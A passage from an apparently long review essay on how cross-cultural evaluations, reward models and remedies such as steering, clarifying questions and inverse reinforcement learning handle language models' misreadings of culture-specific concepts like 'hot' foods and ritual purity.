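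The lean may partly reflect how varied the answers were. For death in India, 17 of 20 metaphors described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The average of 20 nearly identical metaphors stays close to that one image, while the average of 20 varied ones is closer to the middle of the whole collection. The American answers and those without a country were both fairly varied for most ideas, so their averages could be close even if the answers shared few images.

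## Which concept errors do cross-cultural evaluations catch, and which do they miss?

Evaluations of how well a model understands other cultures compare its answers with people's survey responses, known cultural facts, the behaviour people expect, or people's own interpretations. A model that misreads a concept can do well on all four kinds of evaluation.

| What the evaluation compares | A good result | How the model could still misread the concept |
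|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | It rates the importance of religion as highly as a country's average citizen | It may not know what people there count as religion |
| Cultural facts | It answers that lychee is hot-natured | It may still offer lychee to a user who feels "bodily hot" |
| Chosen behaviour | It recommends mung bean soup to that user | It may have picked the soup for being low in fat |
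| Interpretation | It explains that the priest is purifying the room with cow dung | It may have memorised this example and misjudge a less famous ritual |

Interpretation is the hardest of the four to fake. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test from 210 core concepts in Chinese and Spanish. They recorded where a concept has only a partial match in the other language or none. The Chinese *yuan*, for example, is an affinity that brings people together, and they warn against simply equating it with the Spanish *destino*. Most of their objective questions include a wrong option based on a known cultural misunderstanding, which a literal reader would probably choose. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese without background information. However, the models are now old, and more than four-fifths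 of the questions are multiple-choice or true/false, formats that don't reveal a model's reasons.

Grading explanations is harder because insiders may interpret the same concept differently. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts judge separately whether an explanation contains errors, how well the evidence supports it, and how plausible they find it. Two Hindus who disagree about whether cow dung purifies a room could then agree that a model had described the priest's view accurately.

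Written reasons are also useful in tests of behaviour. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), native Arabic speakers rated six models' answers to 1,623 prompts from 1 to 5 and explained every rating. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.84, and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, scored 3.83. When raters explained low marks for Gemini, 28% of their explanations cited a secular or Western framing and 6% cited a scriptural or factual error. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%. The scores alone would have suggested that the two models needed the same improvements. The comparison may be unfair to Fanar, because 63% of the prompts came from complaints by users of Fanar's own chat site.

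### When the same average means different things

People in two countries may understand a survey question differently, which was a problem for researchers long before they surveyed language models. Suppose they ask two groups to rate the statement "A kitchen should be pure" from 1 to 5, intending to measure concern for ritual purity on a scale from 0 to 4. Group A thinks the statement is about hygiene. Group B thinks it is about who may enter the kitchen and what they may cook there. Psychologists would describe the expected rating with an equation:

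rating = intercept + loading × concern

The loading is how much the rating rises with each extra point of concern. The intercept is the rating that someone with no concern would give.

| Group | Intercept | Loading | Average concern for ritual purity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hygiene) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B (ritual) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The averages are identical, although group B cares far more about ritual purity. The statement lacks measurement invariance, which researchers usually test at three levels. *Configural* invariance means the same questions go together in every group. *Metric* invariance means the loadings are also equal, and *scalar* invariance means the intercepts are equal too. Comparing averages between groups normally requires all three.

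These tests compare only the pattern of answers across questions, so two groups can pass them without sharing a concept. If group A understood "pure" as "hygienic" in every question and group B didn't, their answers could still show the same pattern.

The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, also uses a phrase that looks as literal as "mother" when it asks whether "most people can be trusted". In 2011, a team led by the sociologist Jan Delhey found that respondents in countries with a Confucian heritage tended to have a narrower circle of people in mind than respondents in rich Western countries.

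Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by José Alemán and Dwayne Woods that the survey's value scales lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the wider dispute, in which Christian Welzel, who created one of the survey's main indices, considers strict invariance too demanding, while Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts conclusions.

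Language models also tend to answer questionnaires inconsistently. Questionnaires often include reversed statements, so someone who agrees with "strangers are usually kind" should disagree with "strangers are usually dangerous". *GYROval* cites evidence that people's scores on the two kinds of statement correlate at between −0.69 and −0.82, as they should. In language models, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81. The models tended to agree with both statements or reject both, so their average scores partly measured their general tendency to agree.

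### Placing models on a map of the world's values

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested how stable a model's survey answers are. It used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular-rational values. Each country's position is based on answers to ten questions about subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. A 2024 study by Yan Tao and colleagues had placed five GPT models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

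Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models and data from 88 countries. They told each model to answer as a human being, using ten descriptions (such as "an average person") in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation.

Ten of the models could be placed on the map, all in its self-expressive half. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic, refused to answer about national pride. The exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

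For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation between models

Each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio of noise to signal was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions.

The count of 49 is probably too high. Independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so statisticians normally square the standard deviations, add them and take the square root. If repeats and wordings each contribute 0.6 and models differ by 1, the published formula gives a ratio of 1.2 and the usual one gives 0.85. The ratio also depends on which models are compared, because its "signal" is how much they differ from one another. A low ratio means that a question can distinguish between models, but their differences may not be cultural.

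Even a perfectly stable position would not show that a model understands the concepts. The model could match a country's average on trust without knowing whom people there mean by "most people".

The human survey data used for comparison can also introduce errors. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) correlated models' judgments of 19 behaviours, such as divorce, with national averages from the World Values Survey. The survey's scale runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), but the researchers counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0. If 80% of a country's respondents rate divorce at 6 and the rest don't answer, the country's average falls from 6 to 4.8. A model that predicted the opinions of the people who answered would then seem too permissive.

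### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations. For moral foundations, they used the older version of the questionnaire, whose purity scale psychologists dispute.

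Rewording the questions changed most models' answers no more than it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

The scores did relate to one another roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But with 17 models, even that correlation narrowly misses the usual two-sided threshold for statistical significance.

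The researchers then compared the scores with how the models behaved when writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas. The scores for sexism and racism correlated negatively with the corresponding behaviour, and the purity score showed no useful relationship with advice on purity dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can hurt women's chances of being hired.

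Jung and colleagues tested only one task for each questionnaire, and their small sample could have missed a moderate relationship. But anyone who uses a purity score to predict how a model will treat religious users needs evidence that the score predicts this, and the study found none.

### A moral dictionary in translation

Researchers can analyse the moral language in a model's explanations instead of giving it a questionnaire. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model, Many Morals*, using Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The revised version covers 13 open-weight models and four collections of moral questions. They machine-translated three from English or Chinese. The fourth, UniMoral, has dilemmas and human judgments collected separately in each language.

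On UniMoral, models agreed with the human majority most in English (an F1 score of 0.75) and least in Hindi (0.32). The researchers conclude that translation can't be the main reason for the English advantage. But each language has its own dilemmas, so the Hindi ones may be harder or more divisive. If each dilemma offers two actions, random guessing would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.32 would suggest a further problem, such as unusable answers or a tendency to choose one option.

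They analysed the explanations given by one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in more detail. Reasoning about outcomes was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty was more common. They therefore argue that language changes a model's verdicts more than its way of reasoning. Another model classified the explanations, and an expert checked 40 of them, all in English or Hindi.

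To find moral values in the text, the researchers used a dictionary that gives each English word five probabilities, for how strongly it signals care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity). They machine-translated the word stems and translated them back into English, and native speakers checked the doubtful cases. The average similarity in meaning between the original and returned words, where 1 is identical, was 0.81 for Hindi, 0.78 for Russian, 0.76 for Spanish, 0.74 for Chinese and 0.68 for Arabic.

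A high score doesn't guarantee the right word. If the software translated "pure" as *saf*, the Hindi word for material cleanness, and then translated *saf* back as "clean", the score would be fairly high because "pure" and "clean" have similar meanings in English. But the Hindi dictionary would then count references to hygiene as references to sanctity. A low score can also be harmless, for instance if "holy" is translated back as "sacred".

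Back-translation also can't detect differences in how strongly speakers moralise a word. Each translated word keeps the probabilities derived from English speakers, who may moralise it more or less than Hindi speakers do. Nor can back-translation detect words that are missing from the dictionary because English has no equivalent. For example, Hindi speakers call food *jutha* if someone has already eaten from it, and many consider such food polluting, but no English entry would produce this word.

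Hindi had the best back-translation score, yet the model's Hindi explanations contained the weakest moral signals. The model may use less moral language in Hindi, or the dictionary may lack the moral words it uses. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that translated scenarios can lose connotations even when their literal meaning survives, and the same is true of a translated dictionary.

A measure can also merge two concepts before anyone translates it. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared moral dilemmas from Reddit with Chinese ones. The Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about institutions, but the standard "authority" category covered both. The researchers split it into filial piety (*xiào*) and institutional loyalty (*zhōng*), which consistently improved their predictions of the models' verdicts. Without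 the split, a difference between dilemmas about parents and dilemmas about employers could have been mistaken for one between Americans and Chinese people.

They also varied the dilemma's language separately from the language the model reasoned in. Changing the reasoning language shifted the rate of harsh verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the dilemma's language. If a test translates everything at once, its results can't show whether a model misread the story or reasoned about it differently.

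### Knowing a convention and using it

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, June 2026) directly tests whether models use what they know about a user's culture. The researchers wrote conversations with users from ten countries and ended each with a question about an image, such as what temperature it shows. A user who had mentioned shopping at the French retailer Fnac, for example, should get an answer in Celsius. The researchers separately asked the models where the user came from.

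The best model in each family identified the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but the models' choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering mostly closed the gap for the larger models, but a substantial gap remained for the smaller ones.

This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than the gap between choosing and producing kin terms, because the models had to infer the background without answer options. Overall accuracy can overstate adaptation, however. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so by the data set's counts a model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right about 70% of the time. The evidence of adaptation is how a model's answers change as clues accumulate.

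Units are also an easy case because nearly everyone in a country follows the same convention, whereas the hot and cold natures of food matter to only some Chinese people.

### Model judges and reward models

Human raters are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to judge another model's answers. *JuICE* (2026) tests how well such judges find cultural mistakes in stories, ideas and advice written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers and two models marked errors in 1,050 responses, and the data set includes only errors that the human checkers accepted.

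In one Indonesian story, the smell of jasmine makes a city pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A fact-checker would pass the sentence because nothing in it is false. A model also wrote that Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles. Korean annotators had never heard of such truffles, but an automated check against a database of cultural norms accepted the claim because an entry in the database described Korean garlic bread as often sweet.

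The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six strongest judges caught 38–69% of factual errors, but only 19–31% of errors where cultural context was missing. They caught 25–55% of wrong connotations, as with the jasmine.

Missed errors explain only part of the low scores. The data set isn't meant to be exhaustive, so a judge would lose points for finding a real error that nobody had labeled. Two of the models used to build the data set are also from the same families as the top scorers. Still, judges that overlook connotation and context are likely to miss many literal readings, because those can also be fluent and factually plausible.

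Reward models have the same weakness, with greater consequences because developers use their scores in training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests whether reward models prefer the better answer on cultural knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures. One large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 73.0%, ranging from 67.6% in Arabic to 78.1% in German. *CRISP* (2026) found that reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on culture-specific preferences, were better at picking culturally suitable answers than much larger general ones.

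Neither result shows why a reward model scores one answer above another. It might score mung bean soup above iced cola because the soup is home-made. A better test would compare warm mung bean soup with warm red bean soup, both home-made and equally sweet, first for a user who feels "bodily hot" and then for one who feels "bodily cold". A reward model that had learned the concept would reverse its ranking for the second user.

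### Whose answer becomes the gold label?

All these tests have to treat some answer as correct, and insiders may not agree on one. Altinisik and colleagues found that raters split between 1 and 5 on the most contested answers, with coherent reasons on both sides. The researchers used the average of three ratings as the label. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 average 3, as do three neutral ratings, so strong disagreement doesn't show in the label.

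The way researchers build a test can produce high agreement among annotators. In *ScopeBench* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 97.44% of the cultural norms, but they had seen the proposed label before voting, and the researchers had already removed norms for which fewer than two of them accepted it. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) describes a wider incentive to choose questions on which annotators will agree, and recommends publishing every annotator's label. Tzeltal interviewees often contradicted even themselves about which plants are hot and which are cold, so removing the disputed cases would remove much of what a model needs to learn.

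Some labels reflect one person's view but aren't marked as such. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined how one multilingual benchmark handled disagreements between its two annotators. The annotators disagreed, and nobody adjudicated, on 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones. In 98.7% of these cases, the benchmark kept the first annotator's label.

National averages hide disagreement on a larger scale. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* that averaging can obscure minority views. If half a country rates divorce at 1 and half at 9, a model that answers 5 matches the average but not any person's rating.

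A model can lose marks for understanding a culture when the answers counted as correct come from people outside it. Two of the collections that Farid and colleagues translated into Hindi kept English speakers' judgments as the correct answers. A model could therefore be marked wrong for judging a dilemma about family duty as most Hindi speakers would. The researchers treat these collections as a way to compare a model's behaviour across languages, not as a record of each community's norms. But a reader who sees only the Hindi score could easily mistake it for a measure of how well the model understands Hindi speakers.

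## What reduces these errors?

An assistant might recommend chilled lamb to a user in China who feels "bodily hot". At least four faults could produce this answer, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model doesn't know that lamb is hot-natured | Look it up in a reference work | The book may contradict the user's family |
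| Known but not used | The model classes lamb correctly when asked, but ignores this when it recommends lunch | Tell it to consider the user's background first | Slower answers and more guessing about users |
| Wrong default | The model assumes that she thinks about food as most Americans do | Name her country, steer the model or ask her | Stereotyping |
| Wrong learning signal | Raters preferred literal answers during training | Use raters who know the concept, or better training examples | Expense, and one answer for a whole group |

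A tester can distinguish the first three causes with a few extra prompts. If the model can't identify lamb as hot-natured, it lacks the fact. If it can, but corrects its recommendation only after a reminder to consider the user's background, it had the fact but didn't apply it. If the recommendation changes only when the user mentions that she follows Chinese medicine, the default was wrong. A model that still recommends lamb after these prompts may have learned from bad ratings, but confirming that would require access to the training data.

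Reference entries supply missing facts, as they did when a model had to check the ingredients of Chinese medicines. A model that has the facts but doesn't use them needs a different remedy, such as a reminder about the user's background. In the experiment on units of measurement by Miao and colleagues, this reminder helped more than letting the models reason without it. Llama 3.2 11B did poorly even when users stated their country, apparently because it lacked information about which units each country uses. A list of those units would probably help it more than a reminder.

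### Changing the default

When a prompt doesn't specify a country, models often default to an English-speaking one. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that 60% of Gemma 2 9B's answers to such prompts were closest to American or British culture.

The easiest remedy is to name a country in the prompt, but the results are erratic. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measures the distance between models' survey answers and those of six countries. Prompting DeepSeek-V3.1 for Japan reduced its distance from Japan from 252 to 98, but prompting it for France increased its distance from France from 153 to 209. When prompted for Iran, GPT-5 came no closer to Iran (202 before and 203 after), but its distance from China fell from 237 to 84. The model may have been giving a generic non-Western answer.

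Researchers can also steer a model by strengthening internal features associated with a country. In most comparisons in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, judges found steered answers more faithful to the culture and richer in rare details than answers to prompts that named the culture. Rare details don't always help, because a user who wants an ordinary family dinner may get a festival dish. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't give outsiders.

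A model's assumption about the user's country doesn't reveal all its other defaults. With no clues about the user's country, one Qwen model that Miao and colleagues tested guessed that the user was American 94% of the time, yet the models in the study mostly answered in metric units. A developer who wants to know what "hot" means in a model's answers therefore has to test that word.

### Asking the user

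An assistant that is unsure what a word means could ask the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often identify an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but rarely ask the user about it without that instruction. One example is "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" The user may want a literal translation or, presumably, the name of the marigold that Mexicans use on the Day of the Dead.

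Giving models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask clarifying questions, whether or not the user's question was ambiguous. Retrieval can therefore supply a missing fact but also make a model less likely to check a wrong default interpretation. For example, an assistant that has just retrieved a textbook entry on yogurt may not ask how the user's family classifies it.

People also rarely ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and models in a building task with ambiguous instructions. One person, told to do "the same thing", carried on without asking what that meant and later found that a lot of work needed mirroring. A model told to use "the previous one" offered two interpretations and asked which was right. If people seldom ask, a model that learns only from their conversations will see few examples of good clarifying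 questions.

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) tested 18 models in simulated conversations where the user gradually reveals cultural constraints. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father wants a hotel to host a tea ceremony before his child's wedding. He mentions "ritual items", and the assistant drafts a contract clause permitting them without asking what they are. He then has to point out that he is bringing incense, which is a fire risk. The model judging the conversation still gave the assistant 5 for helpfulness, apparently the top score, so there is little reason to expect that training on such scores would make models ask more questions.

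Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 27,860 high-quality simulated dialogues. The fine-tuned model helped users better in similar conversations and scored higher on separate tests of cultural knowledge and safety. However, the assistant in the training dialogues could see the user's identity and the relevant taboos, so a model that imitates it may learn to guess these things instead of asking.

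Clarifying questions also work only if the model detects the ambiguity. A model that hasn't learned the humoral sense of "cooling" won't offer it as a possible interpretation. No published study seems to have tested whether asking about a folk category leads to better advice.

### Learning rewards from two cultural groups

Inverse reinforcement learning could correct a bad learning signal by learning from behaviour instead of ratings. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Culturally-attuned AI*, using a cooking game with 300 US residents, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino.

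Each participant made onion soup in a kitchen next to another chef's, and the two scored points separately. The other chef was secretly a computer program. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the program had to walk a long way to fetch onions. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the kitchens empty-handed. Participants could leave an onion on the bridge, but this took time they could have spent on their own soup.

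In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was not statistically significant in the last round, after participants had spent a round in the worse kitchen. The researchers used data from the first round to learn a reward for each group. If having an onion oneself is worth 1, the other chef having one is worth 0.27 in the Latino reward and 0.08 in the White reward.

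The researchers then tested whether the rewards generalised. In six new kitchen layouts, the agent with the Latino reward always had a stronger preference for sharing. It also gave more in a different game, where an agent with a regular income can donate money to a poorer one. For this game, the researchers replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand. They didn't ask people to play it, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in the same way.

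Some of the difference between the rewards may come from gender rather than culture. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that men shared more than women, an effect about twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but 22% of the White ones. The researchers still found a difference between the groups after controlling for gender, but they apparently trained the agents on each group's data without this adjustment.

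A more basic limit is that both rewards used the same 18 numbers to describe the game, which covered the chef's position and direction and where the onions were. The method can therefore learn that one group values a feature more, but not that the groups interpret the same move differently. Suppose one community considers it insulting to help someone who hasn't asked. Its members would share only after a call for help, but the 18 numbers don't include the call. Because they would share only some of the time, the algorithm would infer that they cared moderately about sharing. This is the problem of the missing column again, and inferring the reward and construal together would help only if someone had listed the right construal.

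Oliveira and colleagues cite the case of Maasai men in East Africa, who play a standard economic game about trust differently when the researcher presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The possible moves and payments are the same, so a reward that depended only on money couldn't explain the change.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much someone cares about it. With two values, an agent's reward would be:

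reward = w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂

Each V measures how well an action serves one value, and each w is the weight the agent gives that value. The method learns both, but only the weights vary from agent to agent. Suppose V₁ is purity and a system measures it by the bacteria in the water. When a priest at Banaras reveres a filthy river, the system will give him a low weight for purity, although he may care about it more than anyone. It would need a separate V for ritual purity. The researchers tested the method only in simulations of firefighting and choosing a route, not on a disagreement of this kind.

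### Training models to reason with moral theories

Another approach is to train a model's reasoning. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) lists 37 considerations from philosophy and psychology, such as duty, harm and stakeholders' interests. A model first picks the considerations that suit a dilemma and the user's culture, then uses them to reason in the user's language.

The researchers tested this on 1,852 dilemmas in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. They adapted the stories to each culture instead of only translating them, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company. Each dilemma has characters whose values determine the correct answer. In one, a fire chief in Oregon wrongly thinks he may take home wood from trees his firefighters cut down. The character judging him values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest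 mistakes, so the correct answer to whether she would find punishment acceptable is "ambiguous".

Prompting alone was unreliable, so the researchers also trained each model on its own reasoning, using only the examples that reached the correct answer. The table shows average F1 scores on the dilemmas.

| Model | Before | With the MET prompt | With training and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
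| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

The average gain was 3.7 points, and most of it probably came from the training. Qwen3-4B scored 61.4 after training even without the list of considerations, so the list added only 1.4 points. The test also states each character's values, so it measures how well a model applies them. A model could improve on it without getting better at working out what a community means by a concept, and could still confuse ritual purity with hygiene.

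The choice of theories matters too, because the list draws heavily on Western philosophy. Considering "contractarianism" helped in Korean and Chinese, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a Confucian view of obligations as mutual contracts. But "contract" may itself be a misleading English word for that view, because contractarians usually base duties on what people would agree to, and Confucians don't think a son's duty to his father depends on an agreement.

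Other results also cast doubt on the cultural explanation. Training on Korean improved performance in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi improved performance in Korean, but training on Korean slightly reduced performance in Chinese. The researchers conclude that improvements spread between similar languages rather than similar cultures.

More specific training can have larger effects, as fine-tuning on taarof did, but it requires someone to write down the custom's rules first.

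### Restating the concept in simple words

The Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), which the linguist Anna Wierzbicka developed from the 1970s, is a method for defining a word without relying on its nearest English equivalent. It uses about 65 *semantic primes*, such as "someone", "good", "want", "because" and "inside". Its supporters believe that every language can express these meanings and that nobody can define them in simpler terms. A definition built from primes is called an *explication*. Writers may add a few words with more complex meanings, called *molecules*, when primes alone would be too cumbersome.

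The following explication of a hot-natured food is only illustrative, and no NSM specialist or speaker has checked it. Asterisks mark molecules.

- People can eat\* things of this kind.
- Some people think about things of this kind like this:
- "When someone eats\* something of this kind, something happens inside this someone's body.
- Because of this, this someone can feel something inside the body, like people can feel when they are near a fire\*.
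- This is not because of what people can feel when they touch this thing.
- If someone feels like this before, it can be bad if this someone eats\* much of it."

The second line attributes the belief to some people without stating it as fact, and the fifth rules out the literal reading. A model could use such a note when it answers a question about lunch, and a user could correct it line by line.

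The main objection is that nobody has shown the primes to be universal. Boas (2025), in *Semantic frames as an empirical metalanguage for linguistic analysis*, points out that linguists have tested them in only a small share of the world's languages. He also cites research on Pirahã, an Amazonian language that reportedly lacks words for "one" and "two". Boas favours a rival method, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

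A second objection, which matters more for AI systems, is that explications rely heavily on the writer's intuition, as Boas notes. One published explication of "jogging" includes wanting to be healthy, although people also jog for other reasons, such as crossing a park to look under a table. An outsider who misunderstands "pure" will write an explication that repeats the misunderstanding in simple words. Explications can also be too coarse. The one given earlier would fit chilli, which warms even people who have never heard of humours.

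Specialists may also spend weeks or months writing a single explication. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, together called DeepNSM, to write them. On 149 English words, the larger model scored 24.6 on a scale with a maximum of 100, compared with 22.9 for GPT-4o and 22.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a blind ranking, its explications came first 33% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o's.

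The score rewards explications for using primes and for helping other models guess a missing word. The researchers had used the same score to select DeepNSM's training examples, which gave it an advantage. On the guessing part alone, ordinary dictionary definitions did much better than DeepNSM (12.1 against 7.3). Baartmans and colleagues call this result misleading because definitions often contain the word they define, but only 10% of them did. Even if all of those had earned the maximum of 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, still above DeepNSM's score.

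Explications survived translation better than dictionary definitions. After translation into Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, and back, DeepNSM's explications scored 92 out of 100 for similarity to the original, compared with 80 for dictionary definitions. Explications may therefore be useful for carrying a concept between languages once someone has understood it. The test used English words, so it doesn't show that a model can explain a concept English lacks. The researchers recommend that people check every explication before relying on it.

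### When does adapting become stereotyping?

Most of these remedies involve guessing which group the user belongs to. Miao and colleagues warn that adapting to a user's presumed culture can reinforce stereotypes and misjudge people who belong to two cultures.

The cooking game shows that a person's group can be a weak guide to how much they share. If sharing followed a bell curve, the first-round difference implies that a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White one only about 61% of the time. Oliveira and colleagues found that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained just 8% of the variation in sharing. An assistant that gave every Latino user the "Latino" reward would be wrong about many of them.

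Dividing people into narrower cultural groups helps somewhat. Tan and colleagues divided ten regions of East and Southeast Asia into 58 identities, such as Taoist or Buddhist Chinese people in Singapore, because national labels hide differences within a country. But a Singaporean in that group may still think the idea of "hot" and "cold" foods is nonsense.

Whether an assistant should ask what a user means or assume depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an unnecessary question, the assistant should ask whenever its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. It can safely give a user in France the temperature in Celsius, but it shouldn't assume that a user in China chooses food by its "hot" or "cold" nature in traditional Chinese medicine.

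A clarifying question can be about the concept instead of the user's origins. "Do you want something chilled, or something that cools the body?" is quick to answer and doesn't require the assistant to guess the user's nationality. Other questions put a greater burden on the user. An employee who has asked for leave to bury her mother shouldn't have to tell a personnel system whether that woman gave birth to her. A better remedy is for the employer to write a leave policy that doesn't depend on the answer.

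## What should a system do when the belief behind a concept is figurative, false or harmful?

To make some decisions, a system has to take a position on whether a belief is true. If a patient refuses a medicine she needs because it is too "hot", interpreting her correctly may not settle how an assistant should respond. The right response depends partly on how she holds the belief, because people don't mean everything they say in the same way.

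### Are twins really birds?

The Nuer, a cattle-herding people of South Sudan, told the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard that twins are birds. They didn't mean that twins are like birds. *Comparative constitution of twinship strategies and paradoxes* quotes the Nuer usage that a twin is not a person (*ran*) but a bird (*dit*). They also acted on this, often naming twins after birds such as the guineafowl, according to Bishop (2020) in *E. Evans Pritchard the Animistic Religion and Culture of the Nuer*. When a twin died in infancy, they said it had "flown away" and placed the body in the fork of a tree, where birds rest. But nobody expected twins to look like birds. Evans-Pritchard's explanation was that twins and birds both have a special connection with God, who belongs to the sky.

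A system needs information about which conclusions the Nuer draw from their statement that twins are birds, and which they don't. Labelling the statement "literal" or "figurative" wouldn't help much. A system that treated it as a figure of speech might arrange an ordinary burial for an infant twin, contrary to Nuer custom. If it treated the statement as zoology, it might recommend a bird's diet for the surviving twin.

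The French anthropologist Dan Sperber discusses such statements in "Apparently Irrational Beliefs", a 1982 essay later revised for his book *On Anthropological Knowledge*. Some turn out to be figurative. Bororo men in central Brazil say "we are red macaws", which puzzled scholars for decades. Christopher Crocker found that only the men say it, that Bororo women keep macaws as pets, and that the men live with their wives' families and depend on women. He concluded that the men were being ironic about their position.

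Other statements are meant literally. In 1969, an old man called Filate asked Sperber, who was doing fieldwork in southern Ethiopia, to kill a dragon. Filate was sober and sane, and he was serious. He said the dragon had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck, and lived at most two days' walk away.

Sperber argues that people can believe something they only half understand. Suppose Bob hears on the news that stagflation is the main problem of Western economies. He believes it because he trusts the news, although he isn't sure what stagflation is. His belief is reasonable, but he can't work out what follows from it. Sperber thinks people hold most apparently irrational beliefs in the same way, accepting them on the authority of ancestors, priests or travellers without settling exactly what they mean. If Sperber is right, a system shouldn't draw conclusions from such a belief that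 the believer wouldn't draw.

One weakness of Sperber's theory is that it treats an outsider's sense of what is absurd as evidence of how an insider holds a belief. Sperber argues that if holding a belief as plain fact would be irrational, that is reason enough to assume that people don't hold it that way. Sharp (1987), in *Giant Fish, Giant Otters, and Dinosaurs*, also objects to the theory, using beings that the Chipewyan of northern Canada describe. He argues that the shared meaning of these beings is consistently indeterminate, which doesn't fit Sperber's computer-like model of the mind.

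The anthropologist Maurice Bloch doubts that religious beliefs are special. In the comments on *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, a 2010 post by Sperber on the website Cognition and Culture, he compared putting compost on cabbages with pouring rum on the ground for one's ancestors. Someone may do both without thinking, then find when the cabbages fail or they fall ill that they can't fully explain either practice. Sperber replied that people still need a great deal of plain, well-understood knowledge to survive. But he agreed with another commenter that neither what people say nor their silence shows how they hold a belief. This seriously limits a chat system, which has little evidence besides what people say.

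The hot and cold natures of food seem closer to the compost, because people use them for practical decisions such as what to have for dinner.

### When an ordinary phrase looks like a philosophy

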